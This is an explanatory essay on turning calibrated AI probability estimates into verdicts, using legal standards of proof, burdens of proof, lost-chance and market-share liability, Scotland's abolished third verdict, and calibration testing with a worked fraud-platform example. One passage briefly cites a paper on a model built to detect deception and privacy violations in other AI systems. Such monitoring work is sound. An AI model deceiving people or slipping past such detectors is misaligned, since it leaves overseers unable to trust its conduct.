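# How AI Decision Systems Should Turn Calibrated Probabilities into Verdicts

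## From a probability to a binding decision

An AI decision system is software that settles a question about a person or a claim, such as whether a customer committed fraud or whether a seller owes a refund. It usually estimates how likely the claim is to be true, then applies a rule to turn that estimate into a verdict, meaning a binding yes-or-no decision. The rule must convert an estimate that can take any value between 0 and 1 into one of two outcomes, such as closing an account or leaving it open.

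Courts have faced the same problem for centuries, because judges rarely know for certain what happened but must still rule for one side. Common-law countries, whose law grew out of English court decisions, have rules that set how strong the evidence must be and which side loses if it is weaker. An AI system needs an equivalent of each rule, and its code will contain one even if its designers do not choose it deliberately.

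AI already decides or drafts decisions in several settings. In arbitration, where the parties to a dispute agree on a private judge, the American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI. The financial-technology company Lemon and the online dispute-resolution service Kleros have tried AI on consumer disputes. Large online platforms automatically take down posts and suspend accounts. An AI agent that runs errands for a user also makes small verdicts, such as whether an invoice is genuine before it pays. Official rules lag behind these uses, and according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, most judiciaries have relied on piecemeal guidance about AI, though India's Supreme Court departed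 from this in June 2026 with draft regulations.

### What a calibrated probability is

A system's probability estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases it puts at 80% turn out to be true. In an invented example, a payment platform's AI must decide whether each of 1,000 account holders committed fraud, and the platform closes the account of anyone the AI finds guilty. The AI's estimates are calibrated and fall into four groups.

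| Estimated probability of fraud | Account holders | Expected to have committed fraud | Expected to be innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 515 | 485 |

Each expected count is the estimate multiplied by the size of the group, so 0.8 × 200 gives 160. Actual counts would vary a little around these values. If only 110 of the 200 people at 0.8 had committed fraud, the system would be overconfident about that group, because the true rate would be 0.55.

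Calibration is a property of groups. It gives the platform good reason to expect that about 40 of the 200 people given a probability of 0.8 are innocent, but it doesn't help identify them. A calibrated system can also be uninformative. A system that gave all 1,000 account holders a probability of 0.515 would be calibrated, since 515 of them committed fraud, but it would not distinguish between them.

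The example assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated, but a real operator cannot assume this. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, described large language models as poorly calibrated and prone to high confidence in wrong answers. Models have changed a good deal since then, so the operator has to test the system in use.

### Why the number decides nothing by itself

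Suppose the platform assigns a probability of 0.6 to a user belonging to the group. Before the system can reach a decision about the account, someone has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the system finds against the account holder.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false finding, or false positive, is a verdict against an innocent party. A missed finding, or false negative, is a verdict in favour of a party who was liable or guilty. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform closes 600 accounts. About 165 of them belong to innocent people, while 80 people who committed fraud keep theirs. A higher threshold reduces false findings but increases missed ones, and no threshold eliminates both, because every group contains both innocent and guilty people. The uninformative system that puts everyone at 0.515 does far worse at the same threshold, closing all 1,000 accounts,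 485 of them wrongly.

Choosing a threshold means judging which errors are worse, and decision theorists derive the threshold from how much harm each of the two kinds of error does. Better estimates reduce the number of errors that the platform has to trade against each other, but the platform still has to choose a threshold.

### The three standards of proof

Courts express their thresholds as standards of proof, the legal rules for how strong the evidence must be. Common-law courts mainly use three.

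"Preponderance of the evidence", which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, requires that a claim be more likely true than not. It governs most civil cases. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed it as the American default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), reasoning that it splits the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter. American courts apply it in civil cases when a statute or the Constitution requires it. The Constitution requires it, for example, for committing a person to a psychiatric hospital or ending a parent's legal rights over a child. Courts also occasionally apply it when the government takes unusually coercive action, such as stripping a person of citizenship. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the strictest standard and applies in criminal trials.

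*E.M.D. Sales* shows how much the choice of a standard of proof can affect a verdict. Sales representatives sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime, and the company answered that they were "outside salesmen", whom the overtime law exempts. The trial court ruled that the company had not shown this by clear and convincing evidence and ordered it to pay. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a preponderance of the evidence was enough, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the company's evidence met that easier standard. In a better-known example, a criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and he then lost a civil suit over the killings.

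Countries differ in how they match the standard of proof to the stakes. English courts apply the ordinary balance of probabilities even in care proceedings, which can end with another family adopting the child. The UK Supreme Court has described the use of this standard as settled law.

Scholars often assign probabilities to the three standards of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) puts preponderance of the evidence above 0.5 and clear and convincing evidence at about 0.75 to 0.8. It puts proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 0.9 in one place and above 0.95 in another.

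Courts seldom express standards of proof as percentages. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to do so. Their average answers were 54.4% for preponderance, 73.4% for clear and convincing evidence and 90.1% for reasonable doubt. The judges were a convenience sample drawn from training conferences, but two surveys from earlier decades had also put reasonable doubt at about 90%. But when Judge Jack Weinstein polled the ten judges of one federal district in New York, their figures for reasonable doubt ranged from 76% to 95%.

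Many judges think that putting a number on reasonable doubt is a mistake. In one District of Columbia case, a juvenile's robbery verdict rested on a single eyewitness who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The appeals court threw the verdict out, partly because an earlier survey suggested that few judges would accept 80% as proof of guilt. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt a search for "fool's gold". *Taking “Beyond a Reasonable Doubt” Seriously* (Newman, 2019) takes the other side. Newman, a federal appeals judge, would tell jurors to convict only if their certainty is at least 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, but thinks appeals courts today are unlikely to approve an instruction with a number in it. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that this reluctance is a little odd, because courts that refuse to define reasonable doubt readily quote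 the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's ratio, which says it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

A court can state its standard of proof in words because a judge or jury interprets it in each case. Software that compares an estimate with a threshold needs a number, so its designers have to choose one that courts have mostly left unspecified.

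### When the evidence falls short

Judges may not refuse to rule just because a case is unclear. So Lord Hoffmann, in *In re B (Children)* (2008), an English child-protection case, compared the law to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. If the party who has to prove a fact fails, the value is 0, and the court treats the fact as not having happened, even if there is a real possibility that it did.

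The burden of proof is the rule that decides which party loses in this situation, and the default outcome is the result that follows. In a civil court, the default is normally that nothing changes and the plaintiff gets no money. In software, it is whatever the designers built, and a platform that freezes accounts on suspicion may have made a frozen account its default without anyone having argued for it.

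The burden of proof alone decided *Schaffer v. Weast*, an American dispute over schooling for a child with disabilities. The parents thought the school district's plan was inadequate, and the statute did not specify which side had to prove its case. According to Katen's *Schaffer v. Weast*, the evidence was evenly balanced, and the parents won once the burden was placed on the district. The Supreme Court later placed it on the parents. The passage of the ruling reproduced in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005) starts from the ordinary rule that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims. The rule has exceptions. In *E.M.D. Sales*, the employer was the defendant but had to prove that the exemption applied.

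With a standard above 0.5, the burden of proof does more than break ties. Suppose the payment platform adopts a standard of 0.75. If the platform has to prove fraud, it closes the 300 accounts at 0.8 and 0.95. If the account holders have to prove their innocence to the same standard, only the 400 people at 0.2 keep their accounts, since their probability of innocence is 0.8. The 300 people at 0.6 now lose their accounts as well, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

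The burden of production is a separate, lighter duty to put forward some evidence on a point before anyone will consider it. *Section 6 Persuasion and Production* (2011), a guide to administrative law, explains that a party who fails to do this loses the point as a matter of law, before the judge or jury weighs any facts. The two burdens can fall on different parties. The platform might carry the burden of proving fraud, but it could ignore the possibility that a hacker made the payments until the account holder produces some evidence of it, such as a login alert from an unfamiliar device.

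These terms can mislead because sources use them differently. Many lawyers use "burden of proof" for both duties together and call the first the "burden of persuasion", while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "burden of persuasion" as another name for the standard of proof.

Linna and Linna warn of a particular danger for AI, that a system will pick the likelier story when the evidence is thin instead of treating the claim as unproven and applying the burden of proof. Doing so skips a basic protection of fair procedure. To avoid this, the system must estimate its own uncertainty accurately, so the burden of proof depends on calibration as much as the threshold does.

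### Legal probabilism

Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, defines legal probabilism as the view that proving a case means justifying a probability of guilt or liability above some threshold. Only a minority of legal scholars hold this view. Anti-probabilists argue that a high probability is never enough by itself. Some of them want evidence that would give the court knowledge, and others want the explanation that best fits the facts. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that jurors who work with formulas would come to see their task as mechanical and lose sight of its human side.

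Ross argues that any account of proof has a boundary somewhere and that a numerical cut-off only makes it visible. Ross is therefore not persuaded by the common complaint that it is arbitrary to punish at 0.95 and not at 0.94. Ross's argument seems right, and visibility is an advantage in an automated system because a reviewer can find the number and dispute it.

A platform that closes every account whose estimated probability of breaking the rules exceeds a fixed threshold applies legal probabilism in its simplest form. If the anti-probabilists are right, some of its verdicts will be unjustified even when its estimates are perfectly calibrated.

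### Which accounts should the platform close?

If the platform borrowed the three legal standards, taking the lower end of each range, its results would look like this.

| Standard of proof | Threshold | Accounts closed | False findings | Missed findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 0.5 | 600 | 165 | 80 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 0.75 | 300 | 45 | 260 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 420 |

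Small differences in how a standard is worded can change many verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's stricter version of reasonable doubt requires a probability above 0.95, while Newman's requires at least 95 out of 100. The top group has a probability of exactly 0.95, so no accounts are closed under the first standard and 100 are closed under the second.

The last row is also far from Blackstone's ratio. For each innocent person who loses an account, 84 people who committed fraud keep theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against inferring such a ratio from a threshold, because the balance of errors depends on how the probabilities are distributed. Here, 900 of the 1,000 people have probabilities below 0.9.

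The platform is a private company, so courts' use of the three standards doesn't by itself bind it to any of them. The table's error counts don't settle which row is right either. Closing an account may inconvenience one person and end another's business, and the platform may know nothing about the 200 people at 0.8 except that they resemble customers who committed fraud in the past.

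## Identify what the probability describes, and whether the verdict must be all-or-nothing

So far, a probability of 0.8 from the payment platform's AI has meant an 80% chance that the account holder committed fraud. In another model, the same number could be the chance that the platform's human reviewers would close the account, or that the person will commit fraud next year. The designer has to know which event the probability describes before choosing a threshold, because a rule that works well for one event can work badly for another.

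### Three meanings of "80%"

Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, illustrate the difference with an invented traffic accident. Pattie, a cyclist, injures herself swerving to avoid a car that is speeding the wrong way down a street. She sues Delivery Inc. for a million dollars, alleging that one of its drivers, Xavier, was driving the car. She remembers nothing, but a camera caught grainy images of the licence plate. Image-recognition software estimates an 80% probability that the car was Xavier's and a 20% probability that it belonged to Yvette, who has no connection to the company. Both numbers concern a past fact: either Xavier was driving or he wasn't, so a correct answer exists even if nobody can discover it.

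Now suppose both sides agree that Xavier was driving. Delivery has to pay if he was its employee, but not if he was an independent contractor. Canadian law has no simple test for this, so courts weigh the whole relationship, including how much control the company had over Xavier and whether he drove his own car. A second model compares his situation with past judgments and predicts an 80% chance that a court would call him an employee. If 100 cases like Pattie's came to court, the plaintiffs would win about 80.

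Casey and Niblett argue that there is no correct answer for this second number to estimate. The 20 rulings that go the other way may result from differences in judges' attitudes or from details that are not in the model. Many lawyers would insist that the law does favour one side, but even if they were right, the number would still measure how courts rule.

A probability can also describe future conduct. Some courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to flee if released on bail. Casey and Niblett leave such tools aside because the tools predict the consequences of a decision. A person with an 80% chance of committing fraud next year may have done nothing wrong yet. A platform that closes that person's account is taking a precaution and should not describe the closure as a finding of fraud.

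Courts already handle the past and the future differently. In *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), the English judge Lord Diplock explained that a court deciding what happened treats anything more probable than not as certain. When damages depend on what will happen, or on what would have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing, the court estimates the chances and adjusts the award to match. For example, if a plaintiff's injuries have a 30% chance of worsening, the court may add 30% of the extra damages, according to a passage from the Canadian case *Athey v. Leonati* (1996) reproduced by the legal research service Alexi. Pattie's trial could involve both methods. The court would treat it as fact that Xavier was driving, because the probability is 80%, but if Pattie had a 30% chance of needing a $100,000 operation later, it would add $30,000.

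A model's training data usually determine which kind of probability it produces. Suppose the platform trained its AI on accounts that its reviewers had closed for fraud. The model would then predict what reviewers do. If reviewers would close 160 of the 200 accounts that the model scored at 0.8, but only 140 of the account holders had committed fraud, the model would be calibrated as a forecast of reviewers' decisions but overconfident about fraud. Testing the model against those decisions would not reveal the overconfidence.

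### Why a 50% rule suits questions of fact

If the probability that Xavier was driving is 0.8, a court has a 0.2 chance of being wrong if it finds that he was driving and a 0.8 chance if it finds that he wasn't. Choosing the more likely answer always gives the smaller chance of error, so 0.5 is the best threshold when both kinds of error are equally bad.

Casey and Niblett illustrate the point with an urn that holds 80 black balls and 20 white ones. Someone who draws the balls one at a time with closed eyes and guesses "black" every time makes 20 mistakes in 100. Matching the odds by guessing "black" 80 times and "white" 20 times produces more mistakes, though it may seem fairer. About 64 of the "black" guesses and 4 of the "white" ones would be right, leaving about 32 mistakes. Casey and Niblett miscalculate this figure as 28, and correcting it strengthens their argument.

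The same thing happens on the payment platform. With a threshold of 0.5, it makes 245 errors, counting both false and missed findings. If it instead closed accounts at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that 20% of the lowest group and 95% of the highest lost their accounts, it would make about 346 errors.

Casey and Niblett therefore expect AI to raise few new problems when it estimates facts in civil cases. They think scholars have overstated the older worry about purely statistical evidence, such as proof that one company runs 80% of a town's buses. Their argument covers only civil disputes, where the law treats wrongly favoring the plaintiff and wrongly favoring the defendant as roughly equal errors.

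### What the same rule does to predicted rulings

Suppose the system applies a 50% threshold to the prediction that a court would call Xavier an employee. Courts would have ruled that way in 80 of 100 such cases, but the system rules for the plaintiff in all 100, which changes the result in 20 of them. If its developers later retrained the model on these rulings, it would predict a win for the plaintiff with near certainty.

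The larger effect is on cases that never reach a judge, which is most of them. Suppose Pattie and Delivery both know she has an 80% chance of winning a million dollars. They have good reason to settle for about $800,000, which spares both the cost and risk of a trial. If the court applies a 50% threshold to the same prediction, Pattie is certain to win, so she has no reason to accept much less than the full million. A plaintiff with a 20% chance could have settled for about $200,000 without the threshold, but with it her claim is worth nothing.

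The change is greatest near the threshold. Today a claim with a 49% chance of success and one with a 51% chance would each settle for around $500,000. Under the 50% rule, the first would be worth nothing and the second $1 million. Companies that face almost the same legal risk would then have very different incentives to prevent accidents. The parties would also argue over which software to use, because two respectable statistical models can give different probabilities for the same facts. If one gives 49% and the other 51%, the choice of model decides who gets the $1 million.

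Each judge may have a sharp boundary between employees and contractors, but different judges put it in different places, so a plaintiff's chances rise gradually as her case gets stronger. With a single model and a single threshold, her chances jump at the threshold instead. Ross defends sharp cut-offs on the ground that any account of proof has one somewhere, but that defence is less helpful for such a model.

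Whether its removal is a loss depends on why the 20 rulings differed. If those workers had something in their contracts that the model could not see, the threshold gives them the wrong result. If they simply came before judges less sympathetic to plaintiffs, uniform treatment might be fairer than what courts do now, and I think Casey and Niblett give this possibility too little weight. Even so, the threshold would create a new legal rule, that every worker like Xavier is an employee, without any legislature or court having chosen it. A company that trains a refund system on past arbitrators' decisions would make rules in the same way.

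### Scaled awards, lotteries and easy cases

Casey and Niblett consider three other ways to turn a predicted ruling into a decision. Here is how those methods compare with the 50% threshold for million-dollar claims.

| Rule | Claim at 49% | Claim at 51% | Claim at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Award scaled to probability | $490,000 | $510,000 | $800,000 |
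| Liability by lot | 49% chance of $1,000,000 | 51% chance of $1,000,000 | 80% chance of $1,000,000 |
| Automate easy cases only | A judge decides | A judge decides | A judge decides |

Scaling the award keeps settlements close to where they are now and removes the jump at 50%. But nobody wins outright. A defendant with a 2% chance of losing would still have to pay 2% of the claim, which could encourage people to bring weak claims for large sums.

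Drawing lots also preserves settlement values, and it preserves the present mix of results, since 80 of 100 defendants like Delivery would pay and 20 would not. But it would treat identical plaintiffs differently for no reason. Courts already produce some unexplained variation, and a lottery would make it deliberate. No one could tell a losing party what would have changed the result.

The third option automates only the cases where the predicted chance of liability is below 5% or above 95%, and leaves the rest to judges. This disturbs settlements only slightly, because the automated claims were already worth almost nothing or almost the full amount. The cutoffs are hard to choose, though. On the payment platform, none of the four groups is below 5% or above 95%, so the AI would decide nothing. If the AI instead decided cases at 20% or below and 80% or above, it would automate 700 of the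 1,000 cases, but the closer the cutoffs move to 50%, the closer the system comes to a plain 50% threshold. A human judge would also have decided some of the automated cases the other way.

A court could instead show the prediction to a judge as one consideration among others. Casey and Niblett doubt that this would reduce court backlogs much, and they cite research on risk scores showing that judges' freedom to ignore a recommendation reinforced their biases.

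### Courts that divide the loss

Some courts already use scaled awards when a plaintiff cannot prove who or what caused an injury. The clearest cases concern patients whose doctors missed a disease that might have killed them anyway.

Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained to his doctor of stomach trouble from 1995, but the doctor ordered no tests that would have found a tumour until 1999, and Matsuyama died of stomach cancer that October. A jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent. Under the traditional rule, his family could recover no damages for his death because he would probably have died even with good care, while the family of a patient who started with a 51% chance would have received full damages.

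In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court called these results illogical and harsh. It upheld the jury's method, which valued the death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125. The doctor objected that this weakened the standard of proof. The court answered that the injury was the lost chance itself, and that the family still had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that negligence had reduced the patient's chance of survival. So the finding stays binary and only the damages vary. The court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, where reliable survival statistics are more often available.

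English judges reached the opposite result. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had delayed a patient's cancer treatment by nine months. According to the law firm CMS, the trial judge found that this had cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Black's *Ghost of a chance* recounts that the House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance by three votes to two. The disagreement shows that the line between past facts and future chances is not always obvious. Whether a patient would have survived is a hypothetical question. Lord Diplock would weigh the answer by its probability when setting damages, but English law requires proof on the balance of probabilities when the same question decides whether the doctor caused the harm.

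In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed proportional liability when the identity of the wrongdoer was uncertain. Judith Sindell alleged that she developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula. The trial court dismissed her case because, decades later, she could not show which company had made her mother's pills.

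The California Supreme Court revived Sindell's suit by four votes to three. If she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken, each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills. One company had already escaped the suit by showing it made no DES until after she was born.

Suppose a company made 20% of the drug, which did a million dollars of harm to each of 1,000 women. The company would pay each woman $200,000, or $200 million in all, which is about the harm done to the 200 women who probably took its pills. Under a more-likely-than-not rule, it would pay nothing, and neither would any other company with less than half the market.

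Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even when it was "much more likely than not" to have played no part in the plaintiff's injury. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, accepts that this will happen but defends the rule because, across all the cases, victims receive compensation and each company pays for roughly the harm it caused. This defence assumes that making the wrong company pay is not far worse than leaving a victim with nothing, which fits civil law's roughly equal treatment of the two errors.

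The argument does not apply to the payment platform. A drug company pays in many cases, so its overpayments and underpayments tend to cancel out. The plaintiffs also accused every company of the same negligence. An account holder faces one decision and may have done nothing wrong. If the platform confiscated a share of each balance equal to the probability of fraud, all 485 innocent people would lose money, including 320 in the group at 0.2 who would have lost nothing under a 50% threshold.

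### Scotland's third verdict

Criminal courts have also used outcomes between yes and no. For centuries, Scottish juries could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two were both acquittals, and neither allowed a retrial.

Scotland's third verdict, "not proven", was largely an accident. Whiteley (2024) explains in *The Three-Verdict Problem* that seventeenth-century Scottish juries decided whether each alleged fact was proven or not proven, and judges then ruled on guilt. "Not proven" survived after that procedure disappeared, but judges did not tell juries how it differed from "not guilty", and scholars disagreed about the difference. In the nineteenth century, the jurist A. V. Dicey thought "not guilty" meant the jury believed the accused was innocent, which left "not proven" for every case of uncertainty. William Forsyth thought "not guilty" already covered ordinary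 uncertainty, so "not proven" meant the jury had nearly convicted. Whiteley combines these two readings with four modern theories of what "guilty" means and arrives at eight plausible meanings.

Scotland abolished the not proven verdict for new trials on 1 January 2026. At the same time, the number of jurors needed to convict rose from at least eight of the 15 to at least ten. Parliament had voted for the change by 71 to 46 on 17 September 2025, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025). The bill became law on 30 October. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), the justice secretary, Angela Constance, argued that people widely misunderstood the verdict, that it denied complainers closure and that it could leave a lingering stigma on the accused.

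The Law Society had warned that the changes were untested. Because both took effect on the same day, it will be hard to tell which one caused any change in conviction rates. The WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) noted in June that nobody had yet fully assessed the practical effects.

### Should verdicts be finer than yes or no?

Ross, writing before the abolition, thinks it far from obvious that two verdicts are best. An acquittal reveals little because it is compatible with almost any level of suspicion short of proof. An innocent person who is acquitted may still lose a job because of rumours, and the community cannot tell a case of mistaken identity from one that was nearly proved. A third verdict would separate the two. On the platform, a threshold of 0.75 likewise gives the same result to the 400 people at 0.2 and the 300 at 0.6, although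 the evidence against the second group is much stronger.

One complaint is that a middle verdict avoids the decision. Ross replies that uncertainty can be the right final answer, as it is for someone asked whether a fair coin will land heads. A more serious worry is that the court would stigmatize people it has not convicted, some of them innocent. Ross points out that two-verdict systems also leave innocent people under suspicion, but official suspicion can have heavier consequences. Israel has a separate "acquittal on the basis of doubt", which can reduce a person's right to compensation for false imprisonment. Until the late twentieth century, Italy had a third verdict that could justify surveillance.

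Studies of Scottish juries also suggest that a middle verdict makes jurors less likely to convict. This protects some innocent people, but it may also let jurors avoid a hard argument by compromising. Campaigners were especially concerned about rape trials, where Rape Crisis Scotland found "not proven" acquittals more common than for other offences (44% against 20%). Software that applies fixed thresholds will not compromise in this way from case to case, but its designers might, by making the middle band so wide that the system rarely reaches a definite verdict.

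More radical proposals would vary the punishment. Ross describes, but does not endorse, a system that punishes people more severely the more certain the court is of their guilt, and punishes nobody below a minimum level of certainty. In *Justice In-Between*, Picinali uses decision theory to argue that a system with an intermediate verdict and suitable consequences is better than a binary one.

A middle outcome is suitable only if it can have a lower expected loss than both closing the account and leaving it alone. Suppose it does exactly half the harm of closure to an innocent user and stops exactly half the fraud. Its expected loss is then the average of the other two, so it is never lower than the smaller of them. A middle outcome that stops most of the fraud while causing an innocent user little trouble can do better.

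The platform might have such an option. With a threshold of 0.75, it could keep the 300 accounts at 0.6 open but delay their large payments until the holders confirm them. This would affect 180 of the 260 fraudsters the threshold misses, but it would also inconvenience 120 innocent people. If the delay cost small traders a week's income, however, those 120 people would suffer a real penalty on evidence the platform considers too weak to prove fraud.

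## Test the probabilities before use and in use

The counts in the platform's tables are correct only if its four estimates are right. If only 55% of the people at 0.8 had committed fraud, 90 innocent people in that group would lose their accounts at a threshold of 0.75, instead of 40. The operator therefore has to test the estimates before applying a threshold, and keep testing them once the system is deciding cases.

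### Check calibration where the threshold falls

Most tests measure expected calibration error. The tester sorts cases into bands by estimated probability, measures the gap in each band between the average estimate and how often the event occurred, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. Perfect calibration scores 0.

This average can hide a serious error. Suppose the platform's estimates are exact except in the top group, where only 80 of the 100 people at 0.95 committed fraud. The gap between the estimate and the actual rate is 0.15, but the group is a tenth of all cases, so it adds only 0.015 to the calibration error, and that total looks excellent. With a threshold of 0.9, the platform closes only those 100 accounts, and 20 of the holders are innocent instead of the 5 that the estimates imply.

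*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) adds that testers often cannot estimate this error reliably when a system's estimates vary continuously. It proposes a measure that uses whole ranges of estimates, because most decisions depend on which side of a cut-off an estimate falls. A doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% one. The measure still multiplies each gap by the share of cases in the range, so it also gives 0.015 here. The operator has to divide by the share of cases above the threshold to recover the gap of 0.15 that matters to the people losing their accounts.

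Errors can also cancel out between groups. If the 200 people at 0.8 are 100 buyers, 90 of them fraudsters, and 100 sellers, 70 of them fraudsters, the estimate is right overall, but three times as many innocent sellers as innocent buyers lose their accounts. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. The paper uses Jev, a model that answers set questions with probabilities instead of text, to detect failures such as deception and privacy violations in other AI systems. Jev's calibration error was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median error within a single benchmark was 0.168, because Jev's average estimate did not match each benchmark's base rate. Chance alone would produce a median error of about 0.074.

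### How many cases a test needs

If the system estimates 0.95 when it should estimate 0.90, twice as many innocent people will be above the threshold as expected. To detect this error, the platform could investigate a random sample of people scored at 0.95 and raise an alarm if too many are innocent. The table uses an alarm level that a calibrated system would reach less than 5% of the time.

| People investigated | Expected innocent if 0.95 is right | Expected innocent if the truth is 0.90 | Alarm at | Chance of catching the error |
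|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 innocent | 38% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 10 innocent | 55% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 16 innocent | 86% |

These figures come from the binomial distribution, which assumes that the cases are independent. The platform has only 100 people at 0.95, so even if it investigated all of them it would miss the error almost half the time. It would need to wait for about 2,000 cases to collect 200 such people, and about 8,000 to test four countries separately. A test needs roughly 800 people at 0.95 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that the true rate is 0.93.

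### Calibration and discrimination

A threshold also needs discrimination, the ability to give guilty people higher estimates than innocent ones. Testers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The platform's AI scores about 0.80. The system that puts everyone at 0.515 is just as well calibrated but scores 0.5.

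Probabilities can also rank cases fairly well while being far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate its chances on each. On the 87 problems that proved suitable, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its AUROC was still 0.714. It solved three of the eight problems it had put between 80% and 89%, and two of the 42 it had put between 50% and 59%. Nine successes are not many, and mathematics is unlike judging people, but an operator with estimates like these could use them to decide which cases to investigate first, though it would be a mistake to compare them with a threshold of 0.75.

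### Why flags for rare events are often wrong

Even good discrimination may not be enough when the thing to be proved is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows this for the risk tools that American courts consult when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 defendants, 3%, or 300, would be arrested for a violent felony if released. A tool flags 40% of those 300 people and 10% of the other 9,700. That makes 120 correct flags and 970 wrong ones, so the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 11%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 40% divided by 10%, or 4.

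To put this generally, let π be the base rate, s the share of true cases that the tool flags, and q the share of false cases that it flags. Bayes' theorem gives

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

and dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a simpler form:

correct flags / wrong flags = (s / q) × π / (1 − π)

Here s / q is the likelihood ratio, and π / (1 − π) is the odds before anyone sees the flag. A flag is right at least half the time if the left side is at least 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of at least (1 − π) / π. At a base rate of 3%, that is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. For a higher precision α, the requirement grows by a factor of α / (1 − α).

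| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for 50% precision | For 75% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 3% | 32 | 97 | 291 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 891 |

Pollanen estimates that current pretrial tools reach ratios of about 2 to 6. The direct evidence is a public dataset of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool. Its high-risk flag for violence flagged 39.6% of those who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. The dataset defines violent reoffending broadly, which gives a base rate of 17.3%, and 47% of the people flagged went on to reoffend violently. At a base rate of 3%, only 12% would. The evidence for other tools is looser, because Pollanen infers their ratios from published AUROC scores of around 0.64 to 0.68. Even a tool at the top of the estimated range would need a ratio about five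 times higher to reach 32.

The bound is much easier to meet for common events. Between 20% and 30% of released defendants are arrested again for some offense, so a flag needs a ratio of no more than 4 to be right half the time. Pollanen uses 50% only as a familiar benchmark. The federal bail statute requires clear and convincing evidence that a defendant is dangerous. If courts read that standard as a 75% probability, a flag would need a ratio of about 97 at a base rate of 3%.

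The payment platform could hit the same problem if it ran its AI on more accounts. Suppose its 1,000 cases were accounts that an earlier filter had flagged as suspicious, which is why 51.5% of the holders were fraudsters. The AI gave a score of 0.95 to 95 of the 515 fraudsters and 5 of the 485 innocent people, so that score has a likelihood ratio of about 18. Now the platform runs the same AI on all its customers, 1% of whom commit fraud. If that ratio still holds, a customer who scores 0.95 has about a 15% chance of being a fraudster.

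### What recalibration can fix

An operator who discovers this can recalibrate the system by using cases with known answers to fit a formula that converts each score into the frequency observed at that score. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.15. But the usual formulas keep everyone in the same order, so any threshold on the new scale flags the same people as some threshold on the old one, with the same shares s and q and the same likelihood ratio. Pollanen proves this for every strictly increasing formula. Some methods merge neighbouring scores, which can lose distinctions between people but cannot add any. The platform would learn that nobody reaches its threshold of 0.75, but it would be no better at finding the fraudsters.

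The operator needs more or better evidence to raise the likelihood ratio, and even a weak source sometimes helps. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that, for panels of AI judges that compare pairs of answers, calibrating the whole panel on labelled cases usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate judges. A weak judge's disagreement can mark a doubtful case. The gain is smallest when the judges repeat one another. Pollanen doubts that criminal records contain enough new signal to close the gap for pretrial tools, and opposes collecting more invasive data to close it.

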